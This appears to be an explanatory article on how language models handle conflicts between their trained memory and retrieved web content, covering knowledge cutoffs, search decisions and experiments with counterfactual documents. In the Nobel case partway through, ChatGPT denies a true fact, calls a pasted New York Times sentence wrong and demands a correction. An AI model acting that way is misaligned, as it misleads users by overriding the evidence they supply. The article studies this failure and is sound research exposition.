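# When a language model's memory conflicts with newer information it retrieves

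## What a model remembers, what retrieval adds, and how the two can conflict

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on two sources when it answers a factual question. One is what it retained from training, which ended on some past date. The other is the text it receives with the question, which now often includes web search results. Because facts change after training ends, the two sources can disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A model may search the web, include a link in its reply and still give an answer that stopped being true months ago.

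*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) traces how GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, gave an outdated answer despite running a search. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's website, and got 18 results but opened none of the pages. It answered yes and cited an old article on the site, although Enrique Lores had been CEO since 1 March.

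The change was public well before that. PayPal (2026) announced it on 3 February. According to PayPal's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Chriss stopped being chief executive on 2 February, the finance and operations chief Jamie Miller filled in, and Lores took over on 1 March. The right answer to "Who runs PayPal?" therefore changed twice within a month.

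### Weights and the knowledge cutoff

A language model is a network of numerical weights, usually billions of them. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the process, the weights come to encode facts that recur in the text. For example, after training on many sentences about PayPal's management, the network assigns a high probability to "Chriss" as the continuation of "The CEO of PayPal is". A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can answer from its weights alone.

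The weights contain no table of facts that an engineer could open and correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture (Augenstein, 2025), describes an experiment on the neurons in which earlier work had located most of a model's knowledge. Removing most of these neurons did not change the model's predictions much. Researchers usually measure a model's memory from its answers instead, by asking a question without providing documents or a search tool and recording the closed-book answer.

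A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists that model's cutoff as 16 February 2026. Chriss had left two weeks before that date, and Lores started two weeks after it. If cutoffs were sharp, Luna's memory would have included both Chriss's departure and the successor's name.

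Cutoffs are not sharp, partly because people have written little about the last months before a cutoff when a developer collects the text. They go on writing about an event for years, first in news reports and later in annual reports, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions. Text collected up to mid-February 2026 could include at most two weeks of writing about the change at PayPal, against roughly two and a half years of writing from Chriss's tenure. Two dates that Anthropic publishes for its models give an idea of the size of the effect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of model specifications, lists a "reliable" cutoff, up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, separately from the date at which the training data end. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, five months before the July 2025 end of training data given in Anthropic's *How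 up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. For Fable 5.1 both dates are June 2026, so users cannot find a model's reliable cutoff by subtracting a fixed number of months from the end of its training data.

Outsiders can look for where a model's knowledge ends by testing it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' declared cutoffs with the event dates after which models' answers get worse. xAI's Grok-4 answered well on events from early 2021 to late 2024. Its answers about later events were worse, and its refusals rose sharply at about the same point. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff, so a refusal may reflect this training as well as a gap in memory.

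A single model can also have different cutoffs for different sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model matches best. For Wikipedia, they took monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff. For Pythia and two other models trained on a public collection called the Pile, that month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. The RedPajama models best matched versions from mid-2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

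The explanation was that RedPajama's data also contained snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A recent snapshot still holds many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the collection predated 2023. The software developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile, by contrast, included its Wikipedia copy three times on purpose. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without those extra copies, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date. The effective cutoff evidently depends on how many texts carry each version, as well as on the date of the newest one.

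These models were small by present standards, and developers may have cleaned their data better since. Perplexity also measures how well a model fits a wording, which is only indirect evidence of whether it would answer a question with the old value. Still, the result makes a single cutoff date hard to rely on. In the paper's example, a person takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff in 2023, without knowing that its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

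### Retrieval and context

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers mostly leave its weights unchanged and supply newer text when it answers. Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, and adding them to the context. The context is all the text the model is given: the developer's instructions, sometimes today's date, earlier turns of the conversation, the user's question and the retrieved documents.

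A model with web search uses tools by writing requests in a fixed format. Software outside the network carries out each request and adds the result to the context. A typical set has three tools. The first searches the web and returns a list of entries, each with a title, an address and a snippet of a few lines. The second opens a page from the list and returns its text, in portions if the page is long. The third finds a phrase within a page. After each result, the model either makes another request or writes its answer, so its choices partly determine what is in its context. Luna had the 18 search results in its context but no full pages, because it requested none. It had room for them, since OpenAI lists its maximum input as 922,000 tokens, enough for several long books.

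Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a retrieved page about Lores is added to the context, whatever the model learned about Chriss in training is still in the weights and still affects which token it predicts next.

### Three kinds of conflict

The usual classification comes from the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three kinds of conflict.

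A **context-memory conflict** is a disagreement between a document in the context and the model's parametric knowledge. For example, the model's memory gives Chriss, but a retrieved page names Lores. A common cause is that the facts have changed since the model was trained, as another survey, *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), also notes.

An **inter-context conflict** is a disagreement between two documents in the same context. One search can easily return both a 2024 profile of Chriss and a 2026 announcement about Lores.

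An **intra-memory conflict** occurs within the model's weights. The model gives different answers when the same question is worded differently, mostly because its training data contains contradictions. PayPal had a chief executive before Chriss, so any large training collection contains sentences naming at least two people in that role. Xu and colleagues also attribute these conflicts to randomness in how software picks each token and to attempts to edit single facts in the weights, which can leave both the old and new versions in place. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found only two notable earlier studies of this kind of conflict.

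*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this classification to AI agents that keep saved notes as well as written procedures for recurring tasks. It treats a conflict between the notes and the procedures as a special case of inter-context conflict. Engineers often call such notes the agent's "memory", but the agent reads them back as text, so under this classification they are part of the context.

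Luna's error does not fit neatly into one category. The article it cited supported Chriss, and its memory very probably did too, so the two sources agreed but were both out of date. If another snippet named Lores, there was also an inter-context conflict, and Luna followed the older document. The prompt also named Chriss, in a sentence the model only had to confirm.

### A notation for answers with and without documents

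Let q be a question, a a possible answer and c the context that retrieval has added. P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives answer a from memory, and P(a|q,c) is the probability that it gives a with c in front of it. A model produces its answer token by token, so each of these is a product. If a consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then

P(a|q,c) = P(a₁|q,c) × P(a₂|q,c,a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q,c,a₁,…,aₙ₋₁),

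and P(a|q) is the same product without c. The closed-book answer is in principle the a with the highest P(a|q). A context-memory conflict exists when a document in c supports some other answer.

The notation lets us distinguish how much a document changes the probabilities from whether it makes the right answer the most probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that P(Chriss|q) is 0.90 and P(Lores|q) is 0.02, and that adding a page about Lores changes these to 0.55 and 0.40. The page has made "Lores" twenty times as probable, but "Chriss" is still the most probable answer. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will give the right name, Lores, in about four out of ten runs with the same question and page.

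Augenstein describes measures of both quantities. To measure conflict within memory, the group samples many answers to q, sorts them by meaning and computes their semantic entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. This measures how widely the answers scatter, and it is zero when they all mean the same. To measure conflict between context and memory, the group estimates how far the distribution of meanings shifts when c is added.

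Models remember different things, so a document that contradicts one model may agree with another. Xu and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to choose test questions based on what the tested model knows. Many experimenters then create the conflict with a counterfactual document, a text written to state something false. This gives them control but makes the test less realistic. According to Augenstein, a comparison with evidence from real searches showed that outright conflicts were rare in the real evidence and that the synthetic datasets exaggerated how often models go against a document.

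### What can come out

Six outcomes cover most of what a model does when document and memory disagree.

| Outcome | What the model does | Example for PayPal in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct update | Gives the current value from the document although memory holds an older one | "Lores", with his appointment as the source |
| Stale answer | Gives a value that was true at the cutoff and no longer is | "Chriss" |
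| Acceptance of a false document | Drops a correct value for a wrong one in the context | A name from a forged press release |
| Rejection of a true document | Dismisses correct evidence as an error or a fake | "The report about Lores appears to be a mistake" |
| Blended answer | Joins parts of both sources into a claim that neither supports | "Lores has been CEO since 2023" |
| Abstention | Gives no value | "I cannot verify this" |

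The labels describe answers but don't identify their cause. A stale answer can come from memory or from an old web page, and in Luna's case both supported the same answer. "Chriss" was already false on 16 February, Luna's stated cutoff, so it counts as stale only if one treats that date as approximate. Accuracy figures also depend on how abstentions are counted. Walters and colleagues, for example, exclude them, so a model that declines the hard questions can score better than one that attempts them.

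### Why no simple rule works

One policy is for the model to follow the retrieved document because it is newer. Some defend the opposite policy, since anyone can put a falsehood on the web. Xu and colleagues trace these policies to different causes of conflict. When the world has changed since training, researchers take the document to be right and try to make models follow it, but when someone has planted misinformation, they take it to be wrong and try to make models resist it. Methods for one purpose work against the other, and the survey concludes that it is undesirable for a model to follow either source blindly.

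Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a sensible policy would have to weigh:

odds of a change, given the document = prior odds of a change × P(such a document | change) / P(such a document | no change).

A model that always trusts the document treats the last ratio as infinite, whatever the source, while one that always trusts its memory sets the prior odds to zero, whatever the fact. Neither rule is reasonable in the PayPal case. Companies do replace their chief executives, and a company almost never announces a new one on its own site unless it has appointed one, so a model should accept such an announcement. It should reject a page that gives a new boiling point for water, because the mutability of that fact, its likelihood of changing over time, is practically nil.

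A document may also contradict a model's memory because it accurately records an older state of the world. A 2022 article that names Chriss's predecessor contradicts a memory of Chriss, and a model that relied on it to say who runs PayPal now would give an even more outdated answer. A document newer than the model's memory can be out of date too. A news report from 10 February 2026 that names Jamie Miller as interim chief executive was correct that day and is newer than nearly everything in Luna's training data, but it was wrong by March. To use a document properly, a model needs the document's date, the present date and the period the question is about. The period matters because the answer to "Who ran PayPal in 2025?" is still Chriss.

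Xu and colleagues report that some researchers would rather have the model present the answer from memory and the answer from the document separately and let the user decide. That suits questions on which informed people disagree, but the PayPal question had one correct answer on 8 August, and a user given two names would still have had to look up which was right.

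## Deciding whether to search, and what to search for

A document can contradict a model's memory only once it is in the context, and that memory helps determine whether the document gets there. The model often decides for itself whether to search or answer from its weights alone. Many products also have a routing system, software that examines the prompt and determines which tools to use. If a search goes ahead, the model has to word the query and decide when to stop searching. It writes the first query using only its weights, its instructions and the conversation.

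In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) expects a model's decision to search to depend on two signals: low confidence in a fact, and recognition that the question concerns something after the training cutoff. Low confidence is often missing when a fact has changed. A model that remembers Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive may well be confident in the name, so it will search only if something else indicates that the answer may have changed.

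### The Maduro and Nobel denials

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. By 8:35 a.m. Eastern time, the Associated Press had reported the strike and the US announcement of the capture (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026), so a web search could have found the news.

Hours after the raid, Brian Barrett, executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT's began "That didn't happen" and denied both an invasion and a capture. Perplexity, a search-based assistant, rejected the premise of the question, described Maduro as president "as of late 2025" and suggested that any sensational claims came from misinformation. Barrett asked Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models,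 to explain the errors. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which wrote the CJR article, disagreed. On 5 January it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argued that companies advertise live search as the way their products stay current, and that failing to use it on a plain question about the news is "a product defect".

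These explanations are compatible. The model's memory had Maduro in office because of its cutoff, and nothing corrected it because the model didn't search. It is less clear what changed between the two tests. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett and found the problem apparently fixed, which he attributed to a patch by OpenAI. But whether the model searches may also vary from run to run, and one answer on each date is too few to rule that out.

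Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave *Wired* a different explanation, saying that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. The Tow Center took this to mean that the system had spent less computation on the question and may have answered from stale data. Perplexity has not said what set off the flag. If the filter compared the question with a model's memory, a true report of a surprising event would have looked much like a hoax. ChatGPT's denial would have been correct if the raid had been a hoax.

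In a second case, a model kept up a denial over several turns. The philosopher Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Prize. She had won the 2025 Peace Prize. The model replied that she had not, and that people probably had in mind the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she shared in 2024. Earp pasted in a sentence from that week's *New York Times* mentioning her Nobel. ChatGPT called the sentence factually wrong and said the newspaper should correct it.

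It is unclear whether the model could search during this exchange, or whether it did. The replies Earp quotes cite no web page. If search was available, the pasted sentence was a strong reason to use it, because the user and the model disagreed about something anyone could check in seconds. Without a search, the model's only evidence for the prize was what Earp supplied, and the context also contained its own earlier denial as evidence against it. The Sakharov Prize was real and predated the Nobel, so the model could draw on memory to give a plausible account of how the newspaper might have made a mistake.

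### How often models search

Kale measured how often models search when they need to. The test asked 288 questions about the present, such as who a company's CEO is, using cues like "currently". Each answer had changed after February 2025, the later of the knowledge cutoffs of the first two models tested, and the new answer appeared in the top one or two results of a simple Google search. The prompts did not mention searching, and the models could search at most twice per question. In November 2025, GPT-5 mini searched on 252 of the questions (87.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 262 (91.0%). A revised version from August 2026 covers four models, with rates from 87.5% to 93.9%. The models answered no question correctly without searching.

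Searching did not guarantee a right answer either. GPT-5 mini answered 68.4% of the 288 questions correctly and got about 91 wrong, 36 of them without searching. Haiku answered 60.8% correctly and got about 113 wrong, 26 of them without searching. Most of the errors therefore came after the model decided to search, in the wording of the query or the use of the results.

Kale also found that search made the models overconfident, but measured this on a separate set of 783 questions, about facts that predated the cutoffs. The models answered each question with and without search and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 52.3% to 84.6% and Haiku's from 41.4% to 74.7%. It also raised their calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku.

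On the same questions, Kale simulated a rule that allows a search only when the model's confidence in its closed-book answer falls below a threshold. The rule did better than searching on randomly chosen questions, and accuracy peaked well before it searched on every question. I would not extend that result to facts that have changed, since a model that is sure of an outdated name would be above the threshold and never search.

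Models differ much more on everyday prompts. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models and had an automated judge rate the answers on a scale up to 5. They then switched search off and reran each model on the prompts where it had searched.

| Model | Prompts with a search | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off |
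|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Part of the difference comes from the instructions companies give their models. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its searches only from 140 to 169, so the model itself mattered more. Answers to prompts on which the models had not searched scored higher still, and the researchers conclude that models judge quite well when they can do without a search. But the researchers did not also run those prompts with search forced on, and the prompts may have been easier.

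*CIVI* (2026), which tested ten models on civic information, found that the models searched more often the more local the matter was, probably because training data contain less about local government. This fits the idea that models search when they remember little about a topic. But national offices change hands too, and a model is more likely to have an answer about those in memory.

### When the question gives no hint

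Kale's questions included the word "currently", which strongly hints that a search is needed. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares questions with and without such cues, all of which needed a search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the questions that contained a year, "recent" or a similar expression, but on only 77–82% of the rest. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with such cues and 2% of those without them. The researchers sorted the questions after the experiment, using a crude word pattern, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

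Many requests depend on facts they don't mention. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a trip to Normandy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search on, recommended an afternoon at the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. The same model found the closure when asked directly whether the museum was open.

Phukan and colleagues' benchmark pairs direct and indirect questions about a death or the end of a term of office that happened after the tested model's cutoff. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive, and the indirect one asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book. They kept an indirect question only if the model, with search off, recommended the person every time. With search on, they counted an answer as correct if it no longer included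 the person. This may overstate the models' performance somewhat, since search results can change which names a model recommends even if it hasn't detected the death.

At high reasoning effort, a setting that lets models work longer before answering, nearly all the systems got at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths right. When the models used their own search tools, their accuracy on the indirect questions was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. For terms of office, the gaps were 15.0 and 18.7 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check office-holders more readily because office-holders change routinely.

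In some of the failures, the model never searched. At low effort, GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5% of the indirect questions about deaths. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them and did better than every other model. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 23% of them even at high effort, and it had the lowest accuracy on these questions when all models used the same search tool.

### How an outdated belief gets into the query

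A model that searches can still base its query on outdated memory. It may add "2025" to a query in 2026 and get last year's pages. Asked what PayPal's chief executive said about the latest results, it may search for "Alex Chriss earnings call" and find articles from Chriss's tenure. If it searches for a five-day Normandy itinerary, it assumes that the usual sights are open. In each case the results can agree with the model's memory, so no conflict appears in the context and the model has little reason to look further.

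There seems to be no published count of how often models put an old year or a former office-holder into a query. The closest measurement is Phukan and colleagues' analysis of the searches behind wrong answers. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort setting, more than 75% of the failures on deaths came from never searching to check whether the person was still alive. For terms of office, the median share was 50%. These figures count unchecked assumptions, whether or not the model searched for something else.

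Poor wording also has other causes. Kale attributes 39–47% of failed searches on post-cutoff questions to poor wording. In one of Kale's examples, about an earlier date, the model was asked who headed the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named a later chief executive. Such shortening is normal. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the model has to choose which details to keep. Later queries also pick up words from earlier results, so a first result can improve the next query if it names Enrique Lores or make it worse if it names Chriss.

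The user can also supply the outdated premise, as in the PayPal prompt that named Chriss. To measure the effect, Walters and colleagues ask models to check a claim that contains either the old value or the current one. Some models may agree with whatever a user says, so comparing their answers to the two versions shows how far they endorse the outdated claim in particular.

### Deciding when to stop

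After each set of results, the model has to judge whether it has enough information. In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, the median number of queries per searched prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and some prompts led to well over ten. In Kale's test of current facts, GPT-5 mini used its second search on 98 questions and Haiku on 8. Both were less accurate on those questions than on the ones they searched once. Kale blames poor queries, but the questions searched twice were probably harder, since a model is more likely to search again when its first attempt has failed.

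Searching can reduce accuracy as well as improve it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered models' accuracy in declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The harm was greatest on questions that left out necessary context, where models kept looking for evidence that could not settle the answer. When the researchers supplied the missing context, accuracy on the same questions rose.

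## How a model weighs one document against its memory

When a search returns one document that contradicts a model's memory, whether the model changes its answer depends on how well it has learned the fact, how convincing the document is, how plausible the new value is and what instructions are in the prompt. Researchers have mostly studied this with counterfactual documents, so a model that follows the document in their experiments usually gives a false answer.

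### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by taking a passage that contained the answer to a question and replacing every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

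The model was T5, an early language model trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one trained on questions about news articles kept it in up to 75%. Often the model gave neither answer. For example, when the passage gave "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", T5 answered "the oiled bird".

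To summarise such results, Longpre and colleagues defined a memorisation ratio. If pₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and pₛ the share on which it gives the substitute, then

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

The ratio counts only answers that match the document or the model's memory. It is 0 if all of these match the document and 1 if they all match the model's memory.

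Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked eight language models questions without giving them any documents, and had each model write background text supporting its answer. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. One such passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace there and a government website that confirms it. They dropped questions where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its memory was evidently not firm. Each model then chose between its old answer, the new one and "uncertain".

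Most models switched from their remembered answer to the false one they read. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, when models read two false passages and none supporting their memory, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and below 5% for each of the five open models.

Models followed the document more often than their memory in both the 2021 and 2023 studies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes the two results as contradictory, reporting that models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time in the 2021 study and followed the document 96% of the time in the 2023 one. But the 47% is the share of answers that followed the document. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates the 2021 result as 17% original answers and 47% substitute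 answers, which gives a memorisation ratio of 27%. The 96% seems to correspond to ChatGPT's memorisation ratio of 3.7%, so the studies still differ, with ratios of 27% and about 4%.

### Coherent and incoherent documents

The two studies used very different models, which could explain the gap. But when Xie and colleagues tried name-swapping on the models they had tested, the models stuck to their memorized answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. In one example, the edited text read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The edit had changed the city's name but kept the Washington Monument, which fits only the original answer.

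Among the Llama 2 and Vicuna models that Xie and colleagues tested, the larger ones resisted such edits more. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. Longpre and colleagues had seen a similar trend in T5. On questions like those in its training data, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. They attributed the rise to memorisation, but their data cannot show whether memorisation or sensitivity to incoherent text caused it.

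The fluent and swapped passages differed in more than coherence. ChatGPT's passages were consistent, but they also argued for the false answer and supplied invented evidence. The swapped texts in the 2023 study were unusually bad because they started from a passage that a model had written to support the old answer. Those in the 2021 study were better, with human graders judging 84% of the edited passages fluent, against 98% of the originals. Still, a news report or company announcement about a real change has few leftover details that fit only the old answer, so the results with fluent passages are probably the better guide to how models treat such documents.

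A passage can also keep a model from giving its remembered answer without contradicting that answer. Xie and colleagues tested models on questions that the models had answered firmly without any passage. When each question came with one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. Llama 2 7B took an answer from the irrelevant passage in 92.4% of cases.

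### Plausible values and confident memories

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the document was. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answer in the source text. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They distorted names at three levels, changing "Bob Green", for example, to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

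The six models differed mainly in how often they accepted a false document's answer. When a model had answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The other four models fell between 40% and 63%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, all six did much better, keeping the wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

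The further the document's value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. For example, GPT-4o's answer from memory for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, but the correct answer was 30 mg. It switched to the document's value when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that when they replaced a number or date with a word of another type, such as a person's name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on.

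This kind of filter rejects few genuine updates, because a new value is usually plausible. For example, the name of PayPal's next chief executive is likely to seem about as plausible as the last one's. But a forged press release would pass just as easily, and the filter may reject true news that seems implausible, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

Wu and colleagues also tested how a model's confidence in its memory affects how often it follows the document. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. In all six subject areas, the model followed the document less often when that probability was higher. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, which means that raising the probability of the remembered answer from 10% to 90% lowers the rate of following the document by 8 to 36 percentage points.

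They then used these probabilities to choose between the remembered answer and the document-based one. For each question, they ranked each answer by probability among other answers of the same kind and kept the one that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but its rate of wrongly sticking to memory also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the gain depended on a test set full of false documents. For facts that have changed, the rule would do the most harm where the model is most confident of the old value.

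### What more passages do

A search normally returns several documents. Chen and colleagues repeated the name-swapping test with a model that reads up to 100 passages at once, changing the answer in all of them. The memorisation ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on the TriviaQA dataset.

The detailed results suggest that training causes this, although *Three Regimes* attributes it to many passages overwhelming the model's memory. When Chen and colleagues gave only one passage to the model trained on 100 passages, its ratio was 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for a model trained and tested on one. The retrieved passages contained the right answer for 89% of questions when there were 100 passages, but for only about 49% when there was one. A model that almost always finds the answer in its passages during training learns to take it from there. Longpre and colleagues had also found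 that T5 relied more on memory when its training passages were poor.

A model can take an answer from a passage without understanding the passage. Chen and colleagues changed sentences so that they no longer supported the answer, for instance from "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the model trained on 100 passages still gave that answer for 71% of the questions.

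Memory mattered much more when the passages disagreed. With half of the relevant passages changed, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the changed one 25% on Natural Questions, and 59% and 15% on TriviaQA. Xie and colleagues found the same in newer models. With one fluent passage on each side, the memorisation ratios on PopQA were between 43% and 65%, and GPT-4 kept its own answer half the time even when false passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects. PaLM 2's ratio also depended on the order of the passages, at 39% with the supporting passage first and 72% with it second.

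### Earlier answers and instructions

In *Three Regimes*, Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they had tested different situations. In one, the model is given a document and answers. In another, its own earlier answer is also in the context. In a third, the prompt specifies which source to use. The experiments compare these situations using five fairly recent models and 450 PopQA questions, split into three groups of 150 by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

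The contradicting document was one sentence that stated a false answer without hedging, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). In the simplest condition, this sentence came just before the question. In the two-turn condition, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its previous reply, and the user wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. A further test on 100 of the questions included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

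| Model | Followed a lone sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence almost as often when their closed-book answer had been right as when it had been wrong. Jeripity Venkata compared the two cases because the models' closed-book accuracy was only 40% to 62%, so wrong guesses might have explained the rates above. In a version where the prompt reminded the model of its closed-book answer, Claude followed the false sentence on 93.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 95.4% of the others. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 98.2% and 98.3%. Only Llama followed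 the false sentence clearly less often when it had been right, at 56.6% against 83.0%.

The reminder ("You said …") had little effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which still followed the sentence at least 94% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the earlier answer creates real competition only if it appears as the model's own turn in the conversation. But only the two-turn prompt included a notice that a new source disagreed, which may by itself have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek's large drop is partly due to hedging, because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of the two-turn trials.

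In the two-turn condition, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when the subject was familiar. Claude followed it on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed, and GPT-5.5 on 94.6% and 71.0%. The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts, but in its results that is the rate for obscure ones.

A logistic regression measures the same trend by predicting the odds that the model follows the sentence (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't) from the logarithm of the page views. The coefficients ran from −0.38 to −0.50, so each one-unit increase in the logarithm cut the odds by 31% to 40%. If the logarithm is natural, one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in views. For example, if Claude follows the false sentence about one subject 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to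 1. With Claude's coefficient of −0.39, the odds for a subject with ten times as many views are about 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. The trend was weakest in Gemini, where it disappeared in some alternative analyses.

Instructions had by far the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to answer only from the document. They gave it between 6% and 71% of the time when shown the same sentence but told to use their own knowledge. Gemini, which had rarely rejected the false answer in the two-turn test, gave it only 11.8% of the time under these instructions, so it could disregard the document but did not do so by default.

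All the documents in these experiments asserted false values, so following them hurts accuracy on this test, though the same readiness would help with a true update. Most PopQA questions are also about settled matters, such as who directed a film. The documents were bare sentences with no source or date, which gave a model little basis for judging them. The results show that models defer by default to whatever text comes with a question, but they can't show whether a model can tell an update from a falsehood.

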